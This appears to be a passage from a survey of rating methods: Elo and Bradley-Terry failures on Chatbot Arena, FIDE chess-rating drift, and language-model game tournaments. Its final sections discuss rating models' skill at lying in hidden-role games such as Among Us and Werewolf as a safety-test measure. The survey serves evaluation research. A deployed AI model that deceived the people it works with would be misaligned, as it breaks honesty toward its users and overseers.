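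Liu and colleagues designed their equilibrium rating to ignore exact copies, so its stability here confirms that the method works as intended. The similarity between the equilibrium and Elo rankings before they added copies is more informative, with only a few models one or two places apart. Stability also depends on how the method chooses among the possible equilibria. A version that used a standard measure of entropy to choose was not stable when they added copies.

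The fall in Elo is unsurprising, since any average over questions drops when up to half of them are copies of ones the model tends to fail. Whether the rating should drop depends on why the prompts repeat. Counting a question many times may be right if many people really ask it, but ignoring the copies is better if a rival has flooded the leaderboard with them.

The experiment duplicated prompts but did not change the 17 competing models, so it is only indirect evidence about opponents. It is more relevant to attack tests, where the defending model's opponents are in effect the prompts that attackers write. If most attacks in a pool were variants of one trick, they would affect a defender's average in much the same way.

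### Copies of competitors

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates a developer who enters a clone of its own model. On some specialised leaderboards, including those for coding and for longer conversations, adding one clone improved certain models' rank by about eight places on average. The very best and very worst models gained little.

The size of this effect may have more to do with luck than with intransitivity. The large gains occurred on leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, among models whose scores were close to those of many others. Gains were smaller where there were more votes per pair, which suggests that entering twice mainly gives a developer two chances at a lucky score. A distortion caused by failures of additivity would remain however many votes were collected, as it did in the clone examples of the previous section.

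Singh and colleagues saw such luck on the real leaderboard when they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance. They were measuring the advantage of being able to publish the better score, and did not report how the extra copy affected other models' ratings.

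*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests how adding near-copies of agents affects the ranking of the originals, but in synthetic data. The experiment gave each of eight agents a near-copy that always ranked directly above or below it, then measured how accurately various methods ranked the original eight. Errors generally rose, particularly for the top three places, perhaps partly because the same number of evaluations had to cover sixteen agents instead of eight.

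None of these experiments adds copies of an opponent to real votes and measures the effect on the other models. However, real leaderboards already contain many near-copies because developers release new versions and different sizes of the same model.

### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models to test whether the Bradley-Terry model fails for closely related models. Choice theory gives a reason to expect this failure. People compare two nearly identical options on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more reliably than its overall appeal would suggest. When the options are very different, the choice depends more on taste.

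To measure this, they added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ become

$$k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores. They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives. They also made a check that doesn't depend on this formula. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by each model's results against shared opponents. Under additivity the two should match, giving a slope of 1.

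| Relation | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | Multiplier, 2025 votes | Slope, 2023–24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 1 (by definition) | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 |

Votes between two versions of one model were thus more lopsided than Bradley-Terry predicts, by a factor of 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). This factor turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The 2025 data had far fewer votes and gave less certain estimates, but suggested the same effect.

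For unrelated models, the slope of 0.99 means that additivity held very well on average. This is the most direct evidence so far that the cyclic part of Chatbot Arena's win-rate table is small, at least for the patterns this average can detect.

Bakshi and colleagues then corrected the ratings for relatedness. Their nested correction groups models by lab, then generation, then model line, and gives each kind of relative its own multiplier and its own tendency to tie. The leaderboard hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.9999, the average model moved by 2.2 Elo points, and the largest move was 8 points. No two relatives at the version or size level changed order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the corrected pairs had little influence on the overall scores. A different correction, based on how similarly two models write, moved some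 models in the 2025 data by up to 21 points.

Bakshi and colleagues tried several more flexible rating models that give each competitor extra numbers or each pair its own multiplier, including one that can represent cycles. On votes held back from the fit, these reduced the prediction error by at most 0.02%, and they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models that were never matched in the fitting data. The nested correction reduced the error by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. Tang and colleagues had also found that a richer rating model helped little on votes from this leaderboard.

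The multipliers also give a rough estimate of how much an extreme pool could matter. Suppose two versions of a model are 35 Elo points apart when each plays only unrelated opponents, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. If they played only each other, the measured gap would be 35 × 1.37, or about 48 points. The better version would still be favoured, because a positive multiplier can't reverse the order. In the previous section's invented example without a cycle, however, the schedule alone could reverse it.

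### Why the two results differ

Liu and colleagues made the top model's Elo rank fall sharply by changing the evidence while keeping the formula. They made a third to a half of the prompts copies of ones that hurt a particular model, so all of the added evidence counted against that model. Bakshi and colleagues kept every vote and adjusted only the expected results for the 11% of votes between related models, which hardly moved any model in the ranking. Nobody had selected those votes to hurt any model, and the correction usually changed the expected margin only slightly.

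The results are compatible. Liu and colleagues show how far someone could push a leaderboard by repeating chosen prompts, while Bakshi and colleagues show how little the ordinary presence of model families distorts it. In a smaller tournament, the influence of related models depends on which models take part. With two models from each of five labs, 5 of the 45 pairs are related, again 11%, but with five models from each of two labs, 20 of the 45 pairs are related, or 44%, and Chatbot Arena's small correction would be a poor guide to the effect.

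Bakshi and colleagues also tested how adding a near-copy of one option changes a choice, using four language models as judges. Each judge chose the best of three answers to a prompt. In some trials, two of the answers came from related models. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of that pair. When both related models were present, the log-odds of choosing the third model over the related model that was never replaced were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which suggests that near-copies take votes mainly from each other. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 and was no longer clearly different from zero. This effect can't arise in a two-way vote, but it might matter in games with many players.

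### What judged answers can show about contests

The lessons about thin data apply to any rating fitted to wins and losses, and if anything they matter more for safety tests, which are smaller. Arena 55k has an average of about 1,800 votes per model. In the Among Us tournament run by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 18 models played the impostor role 4,108 times in total, an average of about 230 each. Close ranks in such a tournament deserve at least as much suspicion as close ranks on a chatbot leaderboard.

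The reassuring result about additivity does not easily carry over to model-versus-model safety tests, because a model on a leaderboard answers without regard to its opponent. If a judge scored each answer and always chose the higher-scoring one, the judge's choices on a single prompt could never form a cycle. Cycles could appear only when the leaderboard pools different prompts or judges with different tastes.

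Contests have another source of intransitivity, because each model's behaviour affects the other's. A lie may fool one detector and alert another, and an attack may exploit a weakness that only some defenders have. The three Go programs in the previous section show that such intransitivity can occur. A slope of 0.99 on Chatbot Arena is therefore weak evidence that a deception game or an attack test would also be close to additive.

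The check behind that slope is still useful because it needs only a win-rate table with enough matches per pair. An evaluator could run it on a debate tournament to see whether the direct results agree with those implied by shared opponents. If the question is whether a new model beats its predecessor, the two should play each other. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 percentage points in the predicted win rate between related models, however many votes there were. About 400 direct votes are enough to match that accuracy, and more direct votes reduce the error further.

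## What chess ratings show when the pool of players changes

FIDE, the world chess federation, has published Elo ratings since 1971. Its first list had about 600 players and a minimum rating of 2200, according to vladchess's *FIDE Ratings Revisited*. By early 2024, the list had roughly 420,000 players, many of them children, and the minimum was 1000. Growth like this can cause rating drift, in which the skill a given rating represents changes over time because of the pool and not the players. Someone rated 1500 in 2023 may have been much stronger than someone rated 1500 in 2010.

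### How points enter and leave a pool

When two players have the same K (the step size in Elo's update), the winner of a game gains as many points as the loser loses, so the pool's total stays the same. Points enter when a new player receives a first rating, and leave when a player stops competing. If K is the same for everyone, a player who enters at 1300, climbs to 1900 and then retires has taken out of the pool 600 points won from other players.

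Unequal step sizes also add points to the pool or remove them. FIDE sets the step size, K, to 40 for new players and most juniors, 20 for most others, and 10 for players at 2400 or above. A junior with a K of 40 who beats an adult with a K of 20 gains twice as many points as the adult loses.

Suppose a newcomer with a first rating of 1200, who already plays as well as a typical 1600 player, faces an established player correctly rated 1600. FIDE's table gives the established player an expected score of 92% for the 400-point lead (the formula gives 91%). Because the two are equally strong, the established player actually scores 50% on average, and so loses an average of 20 × (0.92 − 0.50) = 8.4 points in their first game, while the newcomer gains 16.8. The established player is now slightly underrated and takes a few points from the next opponent, which passes on part of the loss.

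A high K for juniors creates extra points only when they play people with a lower K. When two improving juniors play each other, one gains exactly the points the other loses, and if they draw every game, neither rating moves, however much both have improved. Regan (2023) notes in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that a player who holds steady against opponents who are 400 points underrated will stay 400 points underrated.

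Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess skill, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player whose official rating was 1845 in July 2023. India had held few rated games during the pandemic, and Regan used a formula for players' growth over that time to estimate her rating at 2398 (another version gave 2224). He calculated that each master who played her ended up with about five fewer rating points, whatever the result, than if her rating had been accurate.

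### A stretched scale

In 2023 FIDE asked Jeff Sonas, a statistician, to check how well its ratings were working. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, compared expected and actual scores in five years of rated games. Players with a 200-point lead were expected to score 76% but scored 68%. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against opponents near 1400 but scored 19%, which is what the expected-score table predicts for a player rated 1144. Players rated near 2000 performed like players rated 1731 against the same opponents. The two groups' ratings therefore differed by about 1,000 points, but their results implied a gap of only 587.

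Sonas got similar results with other opponents and other methods. He concluded that between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% of the published rating differences. If the ratings above 2000 were accurate, the published difference of 1,400 points between 1000 and 2400 reflected a real difference of about 1,000.

Drift need not explain the whole shortfall. Every rating contains some luck, and the higher-rated of two players is more likely to have had good luck, so favourites tend to fall short even in a stable pool. Regan notes that when Sonas applied his corrections to games from 2017 to 2019, the small discrepancy that remained was about what uncertainty in the ratings would produce. The shortfall had been growing for some 15 years, though, which is harder to put down to luck alone. (An influx of players with few games would make ratings noisier too, so it isn't impossible.)

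Sonas mainly blames the formula for first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, which suggests their first ratings were too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points. The two errors roughly cancelled out, since 46% of first ratings fell between 1600 and 1899 and few were at the extremes. From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers were most underrated, and no comparable group of overrated newcomers offset them. Sonas calls the result a "deflation engine". The underrated newcomers would have taken points from the pool even if they had never improved, and many did improve.

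He also points out that the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 on every January list from 2010 to 2024, while the number of lower-rated players grew. He finds it implausible that so few of the newcomers reached master strength. But Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, had fitted a standard curve for population growth under limited resources to the number of players rated at least 2203, and it levelled off near 22,250 without any drift. They fitted the curve to the ratings themselves, so it can't distinguish a real limit on the number of strong players from a downward pull on ratings.

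The better support for Sonas comes from Regan's analysis of move quality, which doesn't use game results. Regan plotted players' ratings against how often they chose the moves that a strong chess program rated best. The relationship was close to a straight line from 2000 upwards, but players below 2000 chose better moves than their ratings implied. When the line was extended below 2000, the moves of a player rated 1000 matched a rating between 1335 and 1400, depending on the measure. Regan still thought it was debatable how large the correction should be, partly because the pandemic had distorted the ratings that Sonas used for 2021 to 2023.

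### The repair of March 2024

FIDE (2023) published a plan to add points to every rating below 2000 according to the formula

$$\text{increase} = 0.40 \times (2000 - \text{rating})$$

| Old rating | Increase | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
| 1300 | 280 | 1580 |
| 1500 | 200 | 1700 |
| 1700 | 120 | 1820 |
| 1950 | 20 | 1970 |

FIDE's rating adjustment took effect on 1 March 2024 and raised about 350,000 ratings, or 85% of the list, as the Chess.com journalist TarjeiJS reported in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*. Before the adjustment, a player rated 1700 had an expected score of 92% against one rated 1300. Afterward, the gap between them fell from 400 points to 240, and the expected score fell to 80%. Every gap below 2000 shrank to 60% of its old size, but the order of players stayed the same.

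FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and added two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results. Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against players rated 1500. Those games alone imply a rating of about 1260. Adding the two draws gives two points in seven games against opponents with an average rating of 1586, which implies about 1425. The imaginary games pull extreme first ratings towards the middle and have less effect as the newcomer plays more real games.

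Sonas simulated what would have happened if FIDE had made these changes in January 2022. In the simulation, about two thirds of the favourites' shortfall over the next two years disappeared. The rest remained mainly because the repair did not adjust ratings above 2000.

Otto Milvang, an arbiter who sits on FIDE's technical commission, objected that the repair would reverse past deflation but "will not stop the deflation for the future". He expected talented young players to keep gaining points at the expense of established ones, and wanted a permanent adjustment that put points back. His complaint that there are no mechanisms against deflation is slightly overstated, because the imaginary draws apply to every new player. But they correct only a player's first rating and don't account for later improvement. Sonas conceded this and named games between improving juniors as the biggest weakness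 in his plan. He mentioned a remedy used in Scotland, where two equally rated juniors who draw both gain points, but hoped FIDE could avoid the extra complexity.

It is hard to tell from the published figures who was right. Vladchess found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and took this as proof that deflation had continued. But the list was gaining about 3,500 players a month. On a list of 420,000, that many newcomers would lower the average by a point a month if they entered about 120 points below it, even if nobody else's rating changed. Sonas's test, which compares favourites' actual scores with their expected scores, would be more informative.

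### Pools that rarely meet

Milvang also objected that nobody could tell how much of the difference between national pools was real. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India. The formula changes these averages to 1882 and 1579, which cuts the gap from 505 points to 303 whether or not the difference is real, and without any games between German and Indian players. Finding the correct gap would require matches between the two groups or a measure of play that doesn't depend on opponents. Regan estimates that regional distortions are 50 to 100 points in many cases.

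Ratings can become far less accurate in a pool with almost no outside contact. Claude Bloodgood, a convicted murderer, played 3,174 rated games in 699 tournaments inside a Virginia prison over about five years from 1994, according to *Killer Bloodgood*, a post on the US Chess forum. By the end of 1996 his rating was 2712. The chess database page *claude frizzel bloodgood* lists him at 2702 and second in the country that year. Virginia players who had faced him told the forum writer that he played more like a 1700, though that figure is only a recollection. The top rating in such a pool can inflate because newly rated prisoners keep bringing in points, and the best player keeps winning them and rarely meets anyone who could win them back.

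Regan, Macieja and Haworth tried using the quality of players' moves to compare pools of players who rarely play each other. They analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open and tentatively concluded that Canadians' FIDE ratings were too low for their standard of play. The usual explanation is that Canadians had few chances to play in FIDE-rated events.

### The 400-point rule

Elo's formula also works badly when opponents' ratings are very far apart. For most of its recent history, FIDE has counted any difference of more than 400 points as 400. Under this rule, a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%, so a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 gains at least 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

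Whether an expected score of 92% is generous to the favourite depends on the pool of players. Sonas looked at games in which a player rated 2400 to 2799 met someone rated at least 412 points lower. The favourites scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. The rule had given masters too many points in 2010 but was almost exactly right by 2023, probably in part because their opponents had become more underrated. FIDE had tightened the rule in January 2022, letting a player benefit from it only once per tournament. Smerdon (2023) argued in *Fide Elo Consultation 400 pt rule* that this mostly hurt weaker professionals and young players trying to qualify for titles. The March 2024 reforms restored the original rule.

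In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, entered small American tournaments to reach the 40 games he needed to compete for a rating-based place in the Candidates, the event that selects the world champion's challenger. He won 11 games against players rated as low as 1800 and gained nine points, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). From 1 October, FIDE began using the full rating difference, instead of capping it at 400 points, for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Against someone rated more than 735 points lower, they now gain nothing for a win, lose five points for a draw and lose ten for a loss. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, described the aim as "No more farming" and said that at least five other top players had regularly done the same as Nakamura.

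In comments published in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Sonas tested expected scores with and without the rule against past results. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, or 96.5%. At that rate, a grandmaster would score about 12.5 points in 13 games. The expected score is about 12 with the 400-point rule, so the grandmaster gains five rating points, but it is 13 without the rule, so the grandmaster loses five.

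So neither version is accurate, and the player's standing depends on how many such games he plays. By Elo's formula, a score of 96.5% corresponds to a lead of about 575 points, but all of these pairs were more than 600 points apart. Sonas suggested capping the difference at 500 or 600 points instead. He was also concerned that a typical result would raise the rating of a player just under 2650 but lower the rating of a player just over it, although he said he had no big problem with the change.

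Other critics were harsher. The grandmaster David Howell called farming a minor problem and said the change would drive strong players away from open tournaments, where many professionals earn their living. He proposed instead that Candidates qualification require a minimum average opponent rating. Bartłomiej Macieja, a former Polish champion, objected that this was the fourth wording of the rule in four years and that FIDE had published no analysis of its effects. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations but said they were unnecessary, as TarjeiJS reported in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*. FIDE has since removed the incentive to farm. It will award no place in the 2028 Candidates by rating, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026).

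### Cycles between rating bands

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for intransitivity in records of more than a billion online games. The researchers sorted players into narrow rating bands and calculated each band's average result against every other band, giving equal weight to games played as White and as Black. They then counted cycles of three bands, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. These cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and rarer towards the top and bottom of the scale. The researchers suggest that the variety of styles and counter-styles in the middle range may be why many players get stuck there.

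This evidence of cycles is weaker than it sounds. The competitors in the table are bands, each of which averages over many people with different styles. A band counts as beating another if its average result is above zero, so chance can easily create cycles among neighbouring bands of nearly equal strength. Where two bands had not played each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. If these gaps were more common at the extremes, they would help explain why cycles were rarer there. The chess table of Bertrand and colleagues, which compared individual players, was transitive in its main component. Chess therefore gives little reason to expect strong cycles, but it is also a poor guide to games of deception, in which one player's success depends on what the other will believe.

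### Whether top ratings inflated

Chess fans have long complained of the opposite drift, inflation, in top ratings. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the world list at 2695, and thirty years later about 45 players were rated above 2700. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out that "inflation" can mean either that a given rating earns a lower rank than it used to or that it indicates weaker play. A 2700 rating certainly no longer puts a player at the top of the world, but it may still indicate the same quality of play.

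In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) tested the second meaning. They collected games between players of almost equal rating from three periods and had the chess program Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. They skipped the first eight turns, when players often rely on memorised openings. The table below shows how often the players chose the program's preferred move.

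| Players' rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 2500 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| 2400 | 51.7% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| 2300 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The percentages don't fall from left to right, as they would if ratings had inflated and later players needed less skill to reach the same rating. The differences are small enough to be mostly noise. A fuller model that also accounted for how much worse the alternative moves were gave nearly the same skill estimates for all three periods. Regan and Haworth conclude that there was little or no inflation and possibly some deflation. On this evidence, the number of players above 2700 has grown because more people play at that level.

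Modern players have databases and computer preparation that Karpov lacked, which may account for some of the improvement. Regan, Macieja and Haworth reply that they are measuring the quality of the moves, wherever the ideas came from. A more serious limitation is that Rybka was an imperfect judge of the very best players. They estimated that, at the search depth they used, it was only about as strong as a player rated 2650 to 2700.

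The result doesn't conflict with Sonas's findings, because the games end in 2009, before low-rated newcomers arrived in large numbers, and come from small events between well-matched players. Regan later said in *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024) that the 2011 data for ratings below 2000 had been visibly unreliable. A rating scale can keep its meaning at the top for decades while it stretches at the bottom, because elite players mostly play one another and drift reaches them slowly.

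### Which mechanisms carry over to AI models

Chess ratings drift mainly because juniors improve faster than their ratings are updated. This problem mostly disappears when the competitors are fixed versions of AI models, since their ability doesn't change. But a developer may update a model without changing its name, and an agent may keep notes from earlier matches. In either case, the old results no longer describe the current competitor.

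A leaderboard that refits all its ratings from the full record also doesn't transfer points from one model to another. A new model has no starting rating, so it can't take points from opponents because that rating was too low. Online Elo still has this problem: if every model starts at 1500, as in the Among Us tournament, a strong model that joined late would take too many points from the first models it met.

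Published ratings can still drift after a refit because the zero point is a convention. Suppose a leaderboard of ten models keeps its average rating at 1500, and two new models rated 1800 join. The average would rise to 1550, so the operator subtracts 50 points from every rating. The ten old models now appear to have declined, although the gaps between them have not changed (provided additivity holds).

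Separated pools cause the same problem in model-versus-model tests, including on leaderboards that retire old models, because refitting the ratings can't make up for missing matches. If two labs each run an attack tournament on their own models, their ratings can't be compared, just as Germany's and India's couldn't. A model that dominates one lab's tournament could, like Bloodgood, owe its high rating to weak opponents.

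The dispute over the 400-point rule applies in part to tests between models. Human favourites score less than the formula predicts, and some of that shortfall comes from rating drift, which a refit would remove. But if the formula is also wrong for large rating gaps, a model tested mainly against much weaker opponents will get a lower rating than an equally good one tested against its peers. Such gaps do occur between models. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 are 1325 points apart, more than twice the 575-point gap implied by the grandmasters' results against players below 2000.

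Regan and Haworth could check chess ratings against a program that judged each move without regard to who won. Most safety tests lack such a check, and no comparable program can grade a lie. Mirakhor's measure, the change in listeners' suspicion, comes closest, but it depends on who is listening. To find out whether this year's models deceive better than last year's, an evaluator therefore has to keep some of the same listeners in the test as anchor opponents whose strength stays fixed.

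## Tournaments in which language models play games against each other

Games between language models resemble a safety contest more than chatbot votes do. Two tournaments from 2026 tested whether results depend on the choice of opponents, and their findings seem to conflict. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games, and their ratings hardly depended on the opponents. In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), agents were trained to play a card game, and their rank against each other did not predict their rank against two language models.

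*Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported many cycles among models in a smaller tournament of board games. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), also a smaller tournament, ranked models in a two-player war game.

| Tournament | Competitors | Games | Games per pair | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social games (18 competitive ones) | 10 language models | 3,778 | 6 in most games | Bradley-Terry with a penalty on extreme scores |
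| Card game, final round | 20 trained agents | 380,000 | 2,000 | Bradley-Terry, and opponents beaten |
| Five board games | 20 language models | 2,850 | 3 in each game | Online Elo |
| War game | 15 language models | 54 | about 0.5 on average | Points per match, and Bradley-Terry |

### Little dependence across 18 games

The games that He and colleagues used range from rock-paper-scissors and bargaining to Werewolf. Every pair of models played each other about equally often, on both sides of each game. The strongest of the ten models was GPT-5-mini, and seven were open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so the pool was well behind the best models of 2026.

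To test for opponent dependence, He and colleagues sorted each model's opponents into three groups: rated more than 30 Elo points above it, within 30 points of it, and more than 30 points below it. They compared the model's win rate against each group with the Elo prediction. In 21 of 25 cases, the two were within two percentage points of each other. The largest errors were about four points. GPT-4o won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini instead of the predicted 42%, and Gemma3-4B won 51% against weaker models instead of 55%. Each of these win rates comes from only 400 to 500 results, so chance could explain either error.

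When each model's rating was refitted using only its results against the top three, middle four or bottom three models, the ratings moved by an average of 8 points. A rating based on three opponents uses about 1,200 results and has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance alone could produce a shift of that size.

This is good evidence against a large effect of the opponent pool in the combined results, but the test was fairly easy to pass. It checked the ratings against the same games that had produced them, and a Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's total predicted wins match its actual wins. All nine of GPT-5-mini's opponents fell into the weaker group, so its predicted and actual win rates (both 68%) had to agree almost exactly. Any other model that won fewer games than predicted against one group had to win more than predicted against another.

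Combining results from 18 games could also hide opponent dependence. If one model beats another at bargaining but loses to it at bluffing, the two look evenly matched overall. The models' rankings did differ by kind of game. The ranking from hidden-role games, in which some players belong to a secret team, had a correlation of 0.96 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.47 for bluffing games and 0.04 for the two economic games.

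Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants can bribe an inspector to let smuggled goods through. As inspector, Qwen3-1.7B searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini searched only 20% and accepted the bribe for the rest, which usually helped the smuggler more than the inspector. Each pair of models played most games only six times, too few to test whether ratings within a single game depend on the opponents.

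### Card players that ranked differently against outsiders

The card game was a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the exploding card without a card to defuse it loses. Ananda Kumar trained agents with five methods, mostly by having them play copies of themselves and other programs. Fifty agents played a round robin with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 then played a second one with 2,000 games per pair. Each of those 20 also played 200 games against each of two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as the agents, converted into text.

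The agents won 89.5% of their games against Qwen and 86.7% against Gemma. Their rank against the language models had a correlation of −0.12 with their rank by number of fellow agents beaten, and −0.28 with their rank by Bradley-Terry rating.

Three agents account for much of this result. Their training reserved at least 40% of matchmaking decisions for fixed opponents, such as a rule-based program, instead of earlier copies of the agent. They did best against the two language models combined, and also against a random player and the rule-based program, but finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the trained agents. The published figures for the other 17 agents give a correlation of about +0.33. Both correlations are imprecise; with 20 agents, a 95% interval around −0.12 runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.35.

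The range of ability was also narrow. The 20 finalists were the best of 50, and the champion won only 54.5% of its games in the final round, which puts it about 31 Elo points above its average opponent. Against the language models, the finalists won between 82.5% and 92.8% of their games. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points over 400 games. The actual standard deviation was 2.9 points, so roughly two thirds of the variance reflects real differences. But including the weaker agents would probably have raised the correlation, because they would probably have done badly against everyone.

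The results were much more consistent when the gaps in strength were wider. Qwen won half of its games against the random player, so under additivity the agents should do equally well against both. They averaged 90.1% against the random player and 89.5% against Qwen. Gemma beat the random player in 66% of games, so the agents should beat Gemma in about 82%. The actual figure was 87%, so the prediction was less accurate here but still a good guide to which side was stronger.

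The two round robins contain a more direct example of the pool changing a ranking. In the 50-agent pool, an agent called A_grpo_final ranked first by rating and won 58.5% of its games, while the second-place agent won 57.0%. Among the 20 finalists, the two changed places, with A_grpo_final winning 53.9% and the other agent 54.5%. Both agents were fixed programs, so neither had improved. The gap between them shifted by about 2.1 percentage points, more than three times the standard error of that shift, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

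In the larger pool, A_grpo_final had done especially well against weak opponents, winning 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The final round left out 30 mostly weaker agents, and nine of the 20 that remained were snapshots from the training run that produced the new leader. If those snapshots play alike, they could affect the ranking in the same way as clones. A_grpo_final still had the second-highest rating in the final round, but it lost to 11 of its 19 opponents, mostly by small margins, and ranked ninth by number of opponents beaten.

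### Whether the cycles are real

In the 50-agent tournament, 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 agents formed a cycle. If every match were a coin flip, 25% would. Since many of these agents were almost equally strong, some of the cycles are probably luck. The 190 pairs among these agents provide stronger evidence. In 26 of them, the lower-rated agent won by a margin whose 95% interval excluded an even result, while chance would produce at most about five such pairs. This shows that additivity failed, but it doesn't prove that there were real cycles, because a rating can put two competitors in the wrong order even when there is no cycle.

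The board game results are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had 20 models play tic-tac-toe, Gomoku (five in a row), Reversi, chess and a game whose rules the two players negotiated beforehand. For each game, they searched the results of the best-of-three matches for loops, in which each model beat the next and the last beat the first. The longest loop contained 19 models in tic-tac-toe and in the negotiated game, 17 in Gomoku and Reversi, and 6 in chess. Zhou and colleagues took the loops as a sign of unstable play and of strengths that don't carry over from one opponent to another.

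They didn't compare the loops with what luck would produce, and luck can easily produce loops when each pair plays only three games. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and additivity holds, so that A beats C 69% of the time. Best-of-three matches among these players would form a loop about 19% of the time, even though their true order is consistent. If all 20 models were equally good, a loop through all of them would be almost certain.

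Most chess games were drawn, and a drawn match produced no arrow, so the smaller loop in chess isn't evidence of a more stable order either. The models did differ in skill in at least some games, such as Gomoku, where DeepSeek-V3 won an average of 17 of its 19 games per round and o4-mini won one. But these results can't show whether the loops reflect more than ordinary upsets.

The war game provides even less evidence. Ricci had models build units, exchange messages and try to destroy each other's base while seeing only part of the map. The 15 models could form 105 pairs but played only 54 matches, so at least 51 pairs never met. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but the 95% interval for its true win rate is 59% to 100%. In a standard Bradley-Terry fit, a model that never loses has no finite rating, so any rating reported for it depends on how the method limits extreme scores.

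The intervals for the top three models overlap. The rankings by points and by Bradley-Terry had a correlation of about 0.99, but Ricci warns that this is not evidence of stability, because both use the same few results. He calls the leaderboard preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pair, with the players swapping sides. That would balance the design, but with 20 matches the standard error on each pair's win rate is still about 11 percentage points, so only strong cycles could be detected.

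### Rating lying and detection

In hidden-role games, each model needs at least two ratings, because hiding a role and working out who is hiding one are different skills. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, for example, use Deception Elo and Detection Elo. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), those ratings suggest that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

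Deception Elo and Detection Elo are hard to compare because the rules may favour one side. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. Impostors won substantially more often than crewmates, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's method rates impostors against crewmates. If impostors won 60% of games between equally skilled models, Deception Elo would tend to settle about 70 points above Detection Elo on average, even if no model was better at lying than at detecting lies.

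He and colleagues measured this imbalance by having every player move at random. In Chameleon, one player has to guess a secret word that the others know, and random play gave that player's side a 200-point advantage. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, random play favored neither side, but the models still differed widely. GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 against the spies and 1076 as a spy, while Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 against the spies and 1050 as a spy. The tendency of reasoning models to deceive better than they detect deception may therefore be specific to Among Us.

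A deception rating also depends on how well the models in the pool detect lies. When He and colleagues had the models play villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its daytime votes for a werewolf, but the four smallest models were not reliably better than chance. Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16% of its votes for a werewolf, when random voting would have given 43%. Fooling such weak opponents takes little skill. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, it won 89% of games against the other models but only 37% against itself.

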